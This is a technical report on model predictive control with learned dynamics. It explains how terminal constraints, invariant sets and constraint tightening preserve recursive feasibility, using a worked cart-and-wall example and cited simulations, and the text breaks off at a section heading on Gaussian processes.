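# Proxy Terminal Constraints in Model Predictive Control with Learned Dynamics: Feasibility and Performance Cost

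## Why a planner with a short horizon needs a terminal constraint

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of steering a system, such as a robot arm, a car or a chemical plant. At regular intervals, the controller measures the system's state, uses a mathematical model to compute the best plan for the next few steps, and carries out only the first step. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the idea to 1963. Computers were too slow for it until the 1970s, when chemical plants, whose processes change slowly, began to use it. Better algorithms and hardware have since made it fast enough for robots, which need a new plan within a fraction of a second.

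A short plan can obey every limit and still end in a state from which the system can't avoid breaking one. For example, a car heading for a wall at 100 km/h from one metre away has not hit it yet, but can no longer stop in time. The usual remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires the last state of every plan to lie in a chosen terminal set, ideally one in which the system can remain forever. For most robots nobody can compute such a set exactly, so engineers use a substitute they can compute. This is a proxy terminal set, which papers usually call an "approximate" or "learned" terminal set.

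A terminal set can be a proxy in two ways. If the dynamics model is learned from data, the real system may be unable to stay in the set, even if the set was computed exactly for the model. If the model is known, the set may still be an approximation because computing it exactly is too hard. A robot can have both problems at once, but they invalidate different parts of the theory.

### The planning problem

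The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The input u is what the controller can choose, such as the vehicle's acceleration. A dynamics model f predicts the next state from the current state and input. The constraints require the state to stay in a set X of allowed states and the input to stay in a set U of allowed inputs. A cost ℓ assigns a number to each state and input, and lower is better. The horizon N is the number of steps in a plan.

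At each step the controller measures the state x and looks for inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

under four conditions:

- x(0) = x: the plan starts at the measured state.
- x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for i = 0, …, N−1: the model links each planned state to the next.
- x(i) lies in X and u(i) lies in U for i = 0, …, N−1: the plan obeys the constraints.
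- x(N) lies in T: the plan ends in the terminal set T, which is a part of X.

The controller applies u(0), discards the other inputs and solves the problem again from the next measured state. The problem is feasible if at least one sequence of inputs meets all four conditions. If none does, the controller has no plan to follow, and the basic method does not specify what to do.

Only the terminal cost F and the terminal set T in the problem concern what happens after the last planned step. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a terminal cost can penalize a bad final state but cannot rule it out. A terminal constraint can rule it out by requiring the plan to end in T. Omitting the constraint amounts to setting T equal to X, so a plan may end in any allowed state.

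### A cart that plans two seconds ahead

Consider a cart on a straight track with a wall 10 metres from the origin. Its state consists of its position p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, and its input u is an acceleration between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. With steps of one second the dynamics are

p⁺ = p + v + u/2 and v⁺ = v + u,

where the plus sign marks the value one second later. The only constraint on the state is p ≤ 10. For now the model is exact.

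The cart starts at p = 0 with v = 4. This state is safe because full braking (u = −1) takes the cart to 3.5, 6, 7.5 and finally 8 metres, where it stops with 2 metres to spare.

Now give the controller a horizon of N = 2, no terminal constraint, and a cost that rewards progress, so that it maximises the position at the end of the plan. That position is

p(2) = 8 + 1.5 u(0) + 0.5 u(1),

which is largest for u = (1, 1). The plan takes the cart to 4.5 metres after one second and to exactly 10 metres after two. It touches the limit without exceeding it, so it is feasible, and it is the best plan that the problem admits. Its final velocity is 6 metres per second, but no condition in the problem concerns that number.

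The controller applies the first input, which brings the cart to p = 4.5 with v = 5, and then plans again. Full braking would bring the cart to 9 metres after one second and 12.5 metres after two, and any other inputs would take it further. No plan meets the constraint p(2) ≤ 10, so the problem is infeasible. The cart is 5.5 metres from the wall but needs 12.5 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 3.7 metres per second. The first input made this collision unavoidable, even though the model had no error and the plan satisfied every constraint.

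The remedy follows from the braking distance. A cart moving at velocity v needs v²/2 metres to stop, so p + v²/2 is the point at which it would come to rest under full braking. Require every plan to end in a state where this stopping point lies no further than the wall:

p + v²/2 ≤ 10 if v ≥ 0, and simply p ≤ 10 if v < 0, when the cart is moving away from the wall.

Full braking leaves the stopping point where it is. Inserting u = −1 into the dynamics gives

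p⁺ + (v⁺)²/2 = (p + v − 1/2) + (v − 1)²/2 = p + v²/2.

When the cart is moving forward at more than half a metre per second, any input milder than full braking moves the stopping point closer to the wall or beyond it. The stopping point moves forward by (1 + u)(v + u/2), which at these speeds is zero for full braking and positive for every other input. The controller therefore cannot regain lost margin while the cart is moving this fast.

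With the terminal constraint in place, the problem at the start is feasible, since full braking for two seconds ends at p = 6, v = 2, with a stopping point of 8 metres. To find the best plan, note that one unit of acceleration in the first second adds 1.5 metres to the final position and one unit in the second second adds only 0.5 metres, while both add the same amount to the final velocity. The best plan therefore brakes fully at the end, with u(1) = −1. The terminal constraint then becomes

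7.5 + 1.5 u(0) + (3 + u(0))²/2 ≤ 10,

and at the limit u(0)² + 9 u(0) + 4 = 0. The solution within the input limits is u(0) = (−9 + √65)/2, about −0.47. Instead of accelerating, the cart starts to brake at once, at a little under half force.

| Time | Without terminal constraint | Stopping point | With terminal constraint | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, 4 m/s | 8 m | 0 m, 4 m/s | 8 m |
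| 1 s | 4.5 m, 5 m/s: no plan exists | 17 m | 3.77 m, 3.53 m/s | 10 m |
| 2 s | – | – | 6.80 m, 2.53 m/s | 10 m |
| 3 s | – | – | 8.83 m, 1.53 m/s | 10 m |

The constraint is no stricter than it needs to be, because the terminal set here contains every state from which the cart can stop in time. An input of −0.47 is also the largest first input after which the cart can still stop at the wall, so a controller with a much longer horizon could not safely apply more in that first second. With a smaller terminal set, the cart would have made less progress.

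Small simulations in teaching material show the same failure. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, uses a similar position-and-velocity system with steps of 0.05 seconds. Stopping from top speed takes ten steps, but the plan covers only five. Without a terminal set, the controller finds a plan five times in a row and then finds none. With one, the controller brakes fully from the first step, and the run succeeds from the same starting state. That state lies on the edge of the feasible region, so a slightly different start would have had no solution even with the terminal set.

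*Recursive feasibility*, a set of course notes, gives a second example that looks similar but has a different cause. Position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, the system starts at position −1 with velocity 1, and the horizon is three steps. The controller runs without trouble when accelerations of up to 0.3 are allowed, but fails after one step when the limit is 0.25. With the lower limit, no controller could keep the system within bounds, because even full braking from the start takes the position to −0.1, 0.55, 0.95 and then 1.1. The violation comes at the fourth step, so the first three-step plan does not include it. A suitable terminal constraint could not have prevented the violation, but it would have made the first optimization problem infeasible, which at least exposes the trouble before the system moves.

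### Invariant sets, safe sets and recursive feasibility

The cart's terminal set works because the cart never has to leave it. A set C of allowed states is control-invariant if, for every state x in C, some allowed input u keeps the next state, f(x, u), in C. From any state in the cart's terminal set with v ≥ 1, full braking leaves the stopping point unchanged, so the cart stays in the set. Between v = 0 and v = 1, full braking makes the cart roll back slightly, and its position remains at or below 10 metres. If the cart is moving away from the wall, it can coast.

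The set of all positions up to 10 metres, at any velocity, is not control-invariant because it includes the state p = 10, v = 6, where the first plan ended.

The true safe set, also called the viability kernel, consists of all states from which the real system can satisfy its constraints forever. It is the largest control-invariant set of the real system. For the cart, it is the terminal set given above if the cart must stay behind the wall at every instant. If the position counts only at whole seconds, the true safe set is slightly larger, by at most 12.5 centimetres. Derajić derives the same shape for a continuous-time version of the example, with a region bounded by a braking parabola together with the states that move away from the wall. In the states between the parabola and the wall, the cart has not yet collided but can no longer avoid doing so. In the example from the course notes,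 about 35% of the permitted combinations of position and velocity lie outside the largest control-invariant set.

A set can lie inside the true safe set without being control-invariant. For example, the set of cart states with p at most 2 and v between 3 and 4 contains only safe states, because the cart can always stop by 10 metres. But from p = 2, v = 4, every allowed input takes the cart to 5.5 metres or beyond, which is outside the set. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, because it means that an approximation of the true safe set can fail as a terminal set even if it contains only safe states.

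One way to obtain control-invariant sets is to work backwards from states in which the system can rest. The M-step backward reachable set of a set A contains the states from which the system can reach A in M steps without breaking any constraint. If A consists of resting states, its backward reachable sets are control-invariant, since the system can reach a resting state and stay there. The feasible states of an MPC problem with horizon N are the N-step backward reachable set of its terminal set.

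The size of the terminal set therefore matters. The simplest valid choice for the cart is standstill anywhere before the wall. A two-step plan must then bring the cart to rest within two seconds, so the problem is feasible only at speeds of up to 2 metres per second, and the safe start at 4 metres per second has no solution. If the terminal set is instead the full safe set, a cart 10 metres from the wall may travel at up to 4.47 metres per second. Both choices prevent a crash, but the smaller set slows the cart down and excludes many safe states. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) describes this loss as potentially drastic.

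Recursive feasibility means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. It guarantees nothing for a system that starts in a state without a solution. According to Kerrigan, in *Robust constraint satisfaction*, a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts inside an invariant set.

### Why an invariant terminal set keeps the problem feasible

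The standard proof builds the next step's plan from the current plan. Suppose the terminal set T is control-invariant and the problem has a solution now, with inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) and states x(0), …, x(N), where x(N) lies in T.

1. Apply the first input. The controller applies u(0), and the real system moves to a new state. The proof takes this state to be x(1), the one that the model predicted. This is the main place where it needs an exact model, and it also needs the absence of disturbances.

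2. Drop the first input and keep the others. Starting from x(1), the inputs u(1), …, u(N−1) lead through x(2), …, x(N) once more. These states satisfied the constraints in the old plan, so they satisfy them in the new one. Here the proof uses the exact model again, because the old states recur only if the system really is at x(1) and the model has not changed in the meantime. A controller that refits a learned model between two steps loses this guarantee, even if the new fit is the better one.

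3. Append one input. The shortened plan has only N−1 steps and ends at x(N), which lies in T. Because T is control-invariant, some allowed input leads from x(N) to another state in T. Append that input, and the plan has its full length and a valid end. For the planning problem itself, T has to be invariant under the model f. For the real system to be able to remain in T, the set must also be invariant under the real dynamics. An exact model makes these two requirements the same.

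4. Repeat. The new plan meets all four conditions, so the next problem has at least one solution. The optimiser may find a better one, but that plan also ends in T, and the argument starts again. Each real state is the first state of a feasible plan and therefore obeys the constraints. The assumption of an exact model returns at every one of these steps, so the proof cannot absorb a single wrong prediction.

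The cart illustrates this argument. Its first plan with the terminal constraint was (−0.47, −1). After one second, dropping the −0.47, keeping the −1 and appending another −1 gives (−1, −1), which is feasible and keeps the stopping point at 10 metres. Here it is also the only feasible plan, because no margin is left. If the real brakes were slightly weaker than the model's, the cart could no longer stop in time.

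Without the terminal constraint, the argument fails at the step that appends the last input. The old plan (1, 1) ended at 10 metres with a velocity of 6. From there, even full braking takes the cart to 15.5 metres, so no input can complete the new plan.

The two kinds of proxy also fail at different points. With learned dynamics, the real state after the first input differs from x(1), so the old plan no longer fits it, however accurate the terminal set is for the model. With an exact model and an approximate set, the shifted part of the plan remains valid, but there may be no suitable input to append. Grüne calls theory "nominal" when it treats the mismatch between model and reality as negligible. The proof above is nominal in this sense, and with a learned model that assumption is questionable at every step.

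The argument also relies on T staying the same from one step to the next. A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, or shares its space with people, has to update its terminal set. Derajić notes that the shifted plan must then end in the new set, so successive sets must be compatible with one another as well as individually invariant.

### Why a long horizon can also work

A terminal constraint compensates for what a short plan leaves out, so a long enough plan does not need one. Suppose the cart has a top speed of 6 metres per second. Full braking then ends its forward motion within six steps and keeps its position at every step as low as possible. If positions are checked at whole seconds, a seven-step horizon is enough to keep the problem feasible without a terminal constraint. After the first input of any feasible plan, six planned steps remain. If the cart could no longer stop in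 time, at least one of the positions at those steps would lie beyond the wall, and the plan would not have been feasible.

Grüne describes how, without a terminal constraint, lengthening the horizon removes states from the feasible set, because longer plans reveal more states that lead to a violation. If the set stops changing at some length, it no longer contains any state that leads to an unavoidable violation, so recursive feasibility follows. For the cart, the set stops changing at six steps, and one further step covers the input the controller is about to apply.

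That length is hard to find for a real system. For the cart, it follows from the top speed and the brakes, and it grows with speed. At 20 metres per second, the same reasoning gives 21 steps. No such formula is available for a robot arm with several joints moving among obstacles, and Grüne considers it difficult to verify that the feasible set has stopped changing. Lunardi and colleagues add that even if the length is known, the controller may be unable to finish the computation between two steps. Other designs avoid terminal constraints by relying on properties of the cost function, but *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes the horizon bounds for one such approach as typically very large.

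## How a terminal set built on a learned model differs from the true safe set

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes an exact model and fixed constraints. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists complications that need further analysis: disturbances, state estimation errors, changing constraints, and optimisations that stop before they finish. A learned model always violates the exactness assumption, because a model identified from finite data inevitably has some approximation error (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). The harm this error does depends on where it occurs. In the cart example, even a model whose predictions have been perfect so far can lead to a crash.

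### A cart with weaker brakes than its model

Suppose an engineer has fitted the cart's model to recorded drives. In the model, full braking slows the cart by 1 metre per second every second, but the real brakes slow it by only 0.8. Milder commands have exactly the predicted effect. The terminal set still comes from the model, so a cart moving forward must end each plan with p + v²/2 ≤ 10.

A plan that ends at p = 2, v = 4 just meets this condition, since 2 + 16/2 = 10. But a cart that brakes at 0.8 needs v²/(2 × 0.8) = 10 metres to stop from this speed, instead of 8. It would stop at p = 12, two metres past the wall, so it hits the wall at about 1.8 metres per second.

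For forward motion, the true safe set is p + v²/1.6 ≤ 10, again ignoring the small difference that arises if the position limit applies only at whole seconds. Its edge lies v²/8 metres short of the proxy's edge. The gap is 0.5 metres at 2 metres per second, 2 metres at 4 and 4.5 metres at 6, so the same braking error produces a much larger gap at high speed.

Now let the controller with the two-second horizon start from p = 0, v = 4, as before. Its plan is again (−0.47, −1).

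| Time | Measured state | Stopping point in the model | Real stopping point | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, 4 m/s | 8 m | 10 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 3.77 m, 3.53 m/s | 10 m | 11.56 m | Yes |
| 2 s | 6.90 m, 2.73 m/s | 10.63 m | 11.56 m | No |

At the start, the cart can avoid the wall only if it brakes fully at once. The controller brakes at a little under half force, and after one second the collision is unavoidable. The planning problem is still feasible at that moment. It becomes infeasible only after the cart has braked fully for one second and ended up further along and faster than predicted. The cart then hits the wall at about 1.6 metres per second.

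The prediction was exact during the first second because the real brakes can deliver the milder command. A monitor comparing predictions with measurements would have detected no error until it was too late.

### Invariant in the model but not in reality

A set that is invariant under the model can lack invariance under the real system even if every state in it is safe.

Suppose the engineer distrusts the brakes and computes the terminal set as if the wall stood at 8 metres, with a top speed of 4 metres per second. Every state in this set is safe, because its real stopping point is at most 10 metres. Full braking keeps the cart in the set under the model, but one second of real full braking takes it from p = 0, v = 4 to p = 3.6, v = 3.2. The stopping point computed with the model is now 8.72 metres, which is past the 8-metre limit, so the cart has left the set although it can still stop at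 the real wall.

The proof fails at step 1, which requires the real state to equal the predicted state x(1). It also fails at step 3, because an input that keeps the model's state in the terminal set may not keep the real system's state there.

The learned model can also be wrong about where the system rests. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) places its terminal set around a state and input that hold the learned model at rest. If a track slopes slightly and the model treats it as level, a cart that stands still in the model rolls in reality. The method therefore requires a margin between the resting state and the constraints, and the size of this margin depends on the model's error bound.

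### Unsafe states inside the set

The set built by assuming full-strength brakes and a wall at 10 metres is worse, because it contains states, such as p = 2, v = 4, from which no input can prevent a collision. A set with even one such state cannot be control-invariant for the real system, because from every state in a control-invariant set the system can obey its constraints forever.

A terminal set can also include unsafe states when the dynamics model is exact and only the set is approximate. In Derajić's method, a neural network estimates a correction, which the controller subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction accounts for the robot's motion, including its braking distance. Because the design keeps the correction from being negative, states inside an observed obstacle never count as safe, however poorly the network is trained. But if the network underestimates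 the correction, a state in which the robot is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast can still count as safe.

For the cart, such a design would always exclude p = 11, but it might include p = 9, v = 3. With an exact model, a plan ending there passes steps 1 and 2 of the proof but fails step 3, because the cart reaches 11.5 metres even under full braking.

### Safe states without invariance

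Removing every unsafe state from the terminal set is not enough to make the proof valid. Suppose the cart again has exact brakes, but an approximation of its true safe set leaves out all speeds between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. A classifier with too few training examples at those speeds could produce this gap.

A cart at p = −2.5, v = 5 must brake fully to stop at the wall. Its two-second plan passes through p = 2, v = 4 and ends at p = 5.5, v = 3, which lies in the terminal set. One second later, the only safe plan ends at p = 8, v = 2, which is in the gap, so the problem is infeasible. The model is exact and every state along the way is safe, but step 3 fails because no input leads from the old endpoint to another state in the set. If the cart follows the rest of its old plan anyway, the next problem is feasible again, because another two seconds of braking end at p = 9.5, v = 1, beyond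 the gap.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) describes when a safe set can be cut down without this damage. It defines a valid control constraint as a collection of state-action pairs (this report calls actions inputs) in which every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action. Combining two valid collections gives another valid one. Removing actions is harmless as long as every state keeps at least one. Removing a state's last action can invalidate the collection, because permitted actions elsewhere may lead to that state. In the cart example, all inputs that speed the cart up can be removed safely, but at p = 5.5, v = 3 full braking is the only safe input, and the gap in the set rules it out.

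A safety margin can shrink a set until only safe states remain, but the smaller set may still not be invariant. For sets computed for a robot arm, Lunardi and colleagues found that invariance failed at just under 1% of the states they sampled near the edge.

### States outside the data

The learned model could easily get the cart's braking wrong even when its data are accurate. Suppose the recorded drives never contain a braking command stronger than −0.5. A straight line fits all the data perfectly and predicts a deceleration of 1 at full braking. The model is wrong only for commands stronger than −0.5, which the data don't include.

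The learned model's predictions for full braking determine the edge of the terminal set, because at the edge only full braking keeps the cart safe. Careful drivers rarely brake hard, so the model has the least data for these predictions.

Formal guarantees have the same limit. *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (Schimperna, Bold and colleagues, 2025) can guarantee its error bounds only in the region where the data were collected, so it adds state constraints that keep the system inside that region. Its numerical example also excludes a strip along the region's edge, where the model's errors are larger.

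If a plan leaves the region covered by the data at its first step, nothing limits the distance between x(1) and the real next state, so no margin chosen in advance can guarantee step 1. If only the terminal set extends beyond that region, the early part of the plan may remain accurate, but step 3 can fail because it relies on the model's behaviour inside the terminal set.

### A set that is out of date

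A terminal set can also be correct when the controller plans and wrong one step later. Suppose the controller refits its model after the first second and gets the correct figure for the brakes, 0.8. The cart is at 3.77 metres and its stopping point in the new model is 11.56 metres, so the problem, which was feasible with the old model, is now infeasible. The new model correctly predicts the collision, but too late for the controller to prevent it. Step 2 of the proof fails because the remaining inputs no longer produce the old states under the new model, and the old endpoint may lie outside the new terminal set.

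Changes in the surroundings have the same effect even if the model is exact. If the cart's stopping point is at 10 metres and a sensor then detects a closed gate at 9 metres, staying inside the old terminal set did not protect the cart. Derajić states that, at minimum, the robot's state must lie in the new safe set at the moment of the update. The robot must be able to avoid the new obstacle and the known ones together. For example, a car that swerves left around a new obstacle may hit a known one on that side.

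### Why feasibility and safety come apart

Feasibility depends on the model, the horizon and the terminal set, while safety depends on the real system and its constraints. If the model is exact and the terminal set is control-invariant, every state with a feasible plan is safe. A feasible problem in an unsafe state is therefore a sign that the model or the set is wrong. After one second, the cart with weak brakes was in an unsafe state, but its problem was still feasible.

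The problem can be infeasible in a safe state even without such an error. At 4 metres per second, the cart that had to end each plan at standstill was safe but had no feasible plan. Model error can also cause this. With the terminal set based on a wall at 8 metres, the cart at p = 3.6, v = 3.2 has no feasible plan, although it can still stop in time.

Lunardi and colleagues prove that if the terminal set contains only states from which the robot can safely stop, the robot can stay safe even after the planning problem becomes infeasible. It follows its last feasible plan to the end and then carries out a stopping manoeuvre. The proof assumes an exact model and enough computing time to find the manoeuvre, but it does not need the terminal set to be invariant.

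A count of infeasible problems is therefore not a count of collisions. This matters for the interpretation of experiments that compare terminal sets.

### A vehicle simulation with three terminal sets

*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024) tested the effect of a wrong terminal set in a vehicle simulation. The controller steered the vehicle along a reference path with varying speed and curvature. The dynamics were linear, with coefficients that depended on speed and curvature, and random noise represented the errors of the linear approximation.

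The state consisted of the steering angle, the heading error and the sideways distance from the path. The two angles had to stay within 45 degrees of zero and the distance within 2 metres. Each of these limits could be broken with a probability of at most 2.5%. The controller planned 0.4 seconds ahead, in four steps of 0.1 seconds.

Knaup and Tsiotras compared three versions of this controller over 20 random runs:

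- The robust version used a terminal set that is invariant for every speed from 1 to 20 metres per second and every curvature in a stated range.
- The nominal version used a set for a single vehicle model with the average speed and average curvature of the trip.
- The remaining version had no terminal constraint.

A run ended when the planning problem had no solution. This happened in none of the 20 runs with the robust set, in 6 with the nominal set and in 3 without a terminal set.

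None of the three versions used a learned model, and all of them planned with the changing coefficients. The nominal and robust versions differed only in their terminal constraints, so comparing them isolates fairly well the effect of computing the terminal set from the wrong dynamics. The robust set lies inside the nominal one. According to Knaup and Tsiotras, the nominal version failed because its set was not invariant once speed and curvature moved away from their averages.

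Twenty runs are too few to show that a wrong terminal set is worse than no terminal set. If both versions were equally likely to fail and all runs were independent, a split of nine failures at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 45% of the time. The corresponding figure for 6 failures against 0 is 2%, so the advantage of the robust set over the nominal set is much better supported. For 3 failures against 0 it is 23%, although the proof gives a further reason to expect no failures with the robust set.

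The comparison also favours the version without a terminal set because the reported counts do not distinguish between two kinds of infeasibility. A terminal constraint can make the problem infeasible while the vehicle could still stay within its limits. Without the constraint, the problem tends to become infeasible only when a violation is a few steps away.

The robust version needed one more change to the proof. The noise in this simulation is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so no finite margin can cover every possible error. Knaup and Tsiotras therefore start each new plan from the probability distribution that the last plan predicted, instead of from the measured state. The new starting point then matches the old prediction by construction, as step 1 requires. The drawbacks are that the guarantee is probabilistic and the planner ignores the latest measurement. In a variant,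 the planner uses the measurement whenever it leads to a feasible problem and otherwise uses the predicted distribution.

### What a guarantee needs when the model is learned

Correcting the terminal set alone is not enough. Suppose the cart's terminal set is the true safe set, p + v²/1.6 ≤ 10, but the planning model still has the stronger brakes. From p = 0, v = 4, the best two-second plan now starts with an input of −0.64 instead of −0.47. After one second the cart is at 3.68 metres with a speed of 3.36 metres per second, and its real stopping point is 10.71 metres. It will still hit the wall, though more slowly, because the plan relied on harder braking in the second step than the real cart can produce. A guarantee therefore has to account for the model's error along the whole plan.

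The analysis usually starts with an upper bound η on the distance between the predicted and the real next state. Schoellig and colleagues describe how the model error can then be treated as a bounded external disturbance. The bound must hold for every state and input that a plan may use. For the cart, a bound estimated from gentle braking would be zero, which is useless for plans that brake harder.

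Schimperna and colleagues show in detail how such a bound repairs the proof. Their models use the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system through functions of its state that evolve linearly. This description requires infinitely many dimensions, so in practice a finite approximation has to be estimated from data. Most of their feasibility argument would work for any learned model with a suitable error bound.

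Besides η, the repaired proof requires a number L that limits how quickly predictions diverge. If two states a distance d apart receive the same input, the model's predictions for the next step are at most L × d apart.

1. After the first input, the real state lies within η of the predicted state x(1), instead of exactly on it.

2. The controller keeps the remaining inputs. Because the new plan starts slightly off, its state after i steps can differ from the corresponding old state by up to Lⁱη. The constraints must leave room for this difference, so the controller uses constraint tightening and plans with stricter limits than the real ones. The state planned for step k has to keep a distance of (1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)η from the edge of the allowed region. In the new plan each state comes one step earlier, where the required distance is smaller by exactly the amount that the error may have used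 up.

3. The appended input must do more than keep the model inside the terminal set T. It has to bring the model to a state at least Lᴺη from the edge of T, because the endpoint of the new plan may be off by that much. Invariance alone does not ensure this. Schimperna and colleagues use a terminal set in which a known controller always moves the model further inward, and they show that this is enough if η is sufficiently small.

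4. The new plan meets the tightened constraints and ends in T, so the argument can repeat.

The cart's original terminal set fails the third step for every error above zero, because a cart at the set's edge moving forward at more than half a metre per second cannot regain any margin. The largest terminal set allows the most ambitious plans but tolerates no error at its edge.

The tightening can take up most of the allowed space. Schimperna and colleagues simulated their method on the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, each limited to between −1.9 and 1.9. With samples around 352 points, they estimated η at 0.05 and L at 2.27. The required distances for the first four steps are about 0.05, 0.16, 0.42 and 1.01. A fifth step would require 2.33, but the edge of the region is only 1.9 from its centre, so the longest possible plan has four steps. With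 samples around 1,327 points, the estimated error was ten times smaller, but the longest plan still had only nine steps, or 0.45 seconds.

A long horizon can replace a terminal constraint when the model is exact, as in the example of the cart with a top speed. But with this kind of tightening, a longer horizon makes the problem harder because the margins grow at every step. Schimperna and colleagues call this the main drawback of their approach and suggest less conservative tightening for future work. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* limits the growth with feedback that shrinks existing deviations. If feedback reduces a deviation to 80% at each step and the model adds an error of up to 0.05, a deviation that starts at zero can grow towards 0.25 but never exceeds it.

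The theorem of Schimperna and colleagues also leaves open whether a particular model is accurate enough. It shows that the guarantee holds if the error is sufficiently small, and they advise reading the result qualitatively because the exact threshold is conservative. Their simulations started at (0.5, 0.5), well inside the limits, so they tested convergence to the target more than feasibility near a constraint. An ordinary learned model brought the system close to the target but left a constant offset. A version forced to be exact at the target brought the system much closer, because the model's errors shrank as the system approached.

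Error bounds and tightening protect a plan only as long as the model and the terminal set stay the same. A controller can keep successive terminal sets compatible by starting with a range of models, making plans that work for all of them, and using new data to rule some out. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that the planning problem stays feasible if it is feasible at the start and each new range lies inside the previous one. If the cart's brakes deliver between 0.7 and 1.1, and new data narrow this to between 0.75 and 0.9, every plan that was safe for the wider range remains safe. A controller that replaces a single estimate of 1 with one of 0.8 has no such protection.

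Many controllers use a single best estimate for their predictions, and changing it means recomputing the terminal set. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) therefore checks whether a new estimate is compatible with the previous one before adopting it. If the check fails, the controller keeps the old estimate but still updates the range of possible errors, so it may plan for a while with a model that it could already improve.

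None of this covers a change in the surroundings. The controller in *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) also narrows its range of models over time, so a terminal set computed once remains valid, and the only reason to recompute it is to make the controller less cautious. But the set depends on the road's curvature, and the proof of recursive feasibility holds only while that curvature is constant.

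## Building a terminal set from the learned model and its error bound

A terminal set for a learned model has to keep the real system within its limits even though the model's predictions are slightly wrong. The usual construction has five steps:

1. Choose an equilibrium: a state, well inside the constraints, together with an input that holds the system there. This fails if the model is wrong about where the system rests.
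2. Design a local controller that returns the system to the equilibrium from nearby states. This needs a model that is accurate around the equilibrium. It fails if the inputs are too weak or cannot influence part of the motion.
3. Bound the prediction error for every state and input that a plan or the local controller may use. Data alone are not enough, because the error between two measurements could be anything. The bound also needs an assumption about how quickly the error can change, and it fails if that assumption is wrong.
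4. Find a set around the equilibrium that the system never leaves under the local controller, whichever error within the bound occurs. Such a set is robustly invariant. There may be none that fits inside the constraints if the errors push the system outward faster than the controller pulls it back.
5. Tighten the constraints along the plan, so that the real system obeys them and reaches the terminal set despite accumulated errors. On a long plan, the margins can use up all the available room.

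### Ending every plan at rest

The simplest terminal sets avoid most of this work. One consists of a single equilibrium. Another contains every allowed state with zero velocity, so each plan only has to bring the robot to a stop. The second is control-invariant if the robot can hold still wherever it stops. But it slows the robot down, as with the cart that could not exceed 2 metres per second when it planned two seconds ahead.

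An arm holding out a load at zero velocity stays at rest only if the motor torque balances gravity. If the learned model underestimates the load, the planned torque is too weak and the arm sinks.

*Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* describes two ways to obtain an equilibrium of a learned model. The engineer can choose a resting state and then search for the input that brings the model's next state as close to it as possible. If the remaining distance is small enough, that state and input can serve as the equilibrium. Alternatively, the engineer can build the model from functions that are all zero at the origin, which makes the origin with zero input an equilibrium of the model regardless of the data. Neither method guarantees that the real system has the same equilibrium.

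Suppose the slope that the cart's model misses adds 0.1 metres per second squared towards the wall. Without braking, the cart rolls 5 metres in ten seconds. A local controller limits the damage. Let p₀ be the planned resting position and let the controller apply

u = −0.25 (p − p₀) − 0.875 v.

The cart now settles 0.4 metres beyond p₀, where the controller brakes with exactly 0.1. A terminal set containing only p₀ at zero velocity is therefore not invariant for the real cart, but a larger set around p₀ can be if it includes this resting point.

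### An ellipsoid around the resting state

The standard way to obtain a larger set is to linearise the model around the equilibrium. If x and u now stand for deviations from the equilibrium, the model becomes x⁺ ≈ Ax + Bu with fixed matrices A and B. The engineer chooses a linear controller u = −Kx, often a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a quadratic cost. Standard software then finds a matrix P for which

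V(x) = xᵀPx

decreases at every step under this controller. V is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that the controller steadily removes. The states with V(x) ≤ α form an ellipsoid, and because V cannot rise, the linear model never leaves it. The engineer increases α until the ellipsoid touches a constraint or the controller would need an input beyond its limit.

The cart's model is already linear. With e = p − p₀ and the controller above, one suitable function is

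V = 2.60 e² + 2.36 e v + 2.02 v²,

which falls by e² + v² at every step. The input limit allows α = 2.41. The resulting ellipse extends 1.12 metres to either side of p₀ and up to 1.27 metres per second, so p₀ must be at least 1.12 metres from the wall. The full safe set is much larger, since it allows 4.47 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall. The ellipse is small because it relies on a gentle controller and on a single resting position.

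A gentle local controller can be an advantage when the model is learned. The hardest braking in the recorded drives was half strength. If the engineer limits the local controller to that level, the ellipse shrinks by half, to 0.56 metres and 0.64 metres per second. Inside it, the controller uses only commands that the data cover and the real brakes can deliver. The smaller ellipse is therefore invariant for the real cart on a level track, even though the model is wrong about full braking. The plan that leads into the ellipse must still not rely on harder braking.

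In general, the ellipsoid can be too small as well as too large. Let r be its radius, measured as √V. Suppose the controller reduces any deviation to 80% in one step, the learned model adds an error of up to L, and the linearisation adds an error of up to 0.2 r². The ellipsoid is robustly invariant if

0.8 r + 0.2 r² + L ≤ r.

For L = 0.02, this holds for radii between 0.11 and 0.89. The model error can push the system out of a smaller ellipsoid, and the linearisation is too inaccurate near the edge of a larger one. For L = 0.05, only a radius of 0.5 works, and for larger errors the method finds no ellipsoid.

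### Gaussian processes and their confidence intervals

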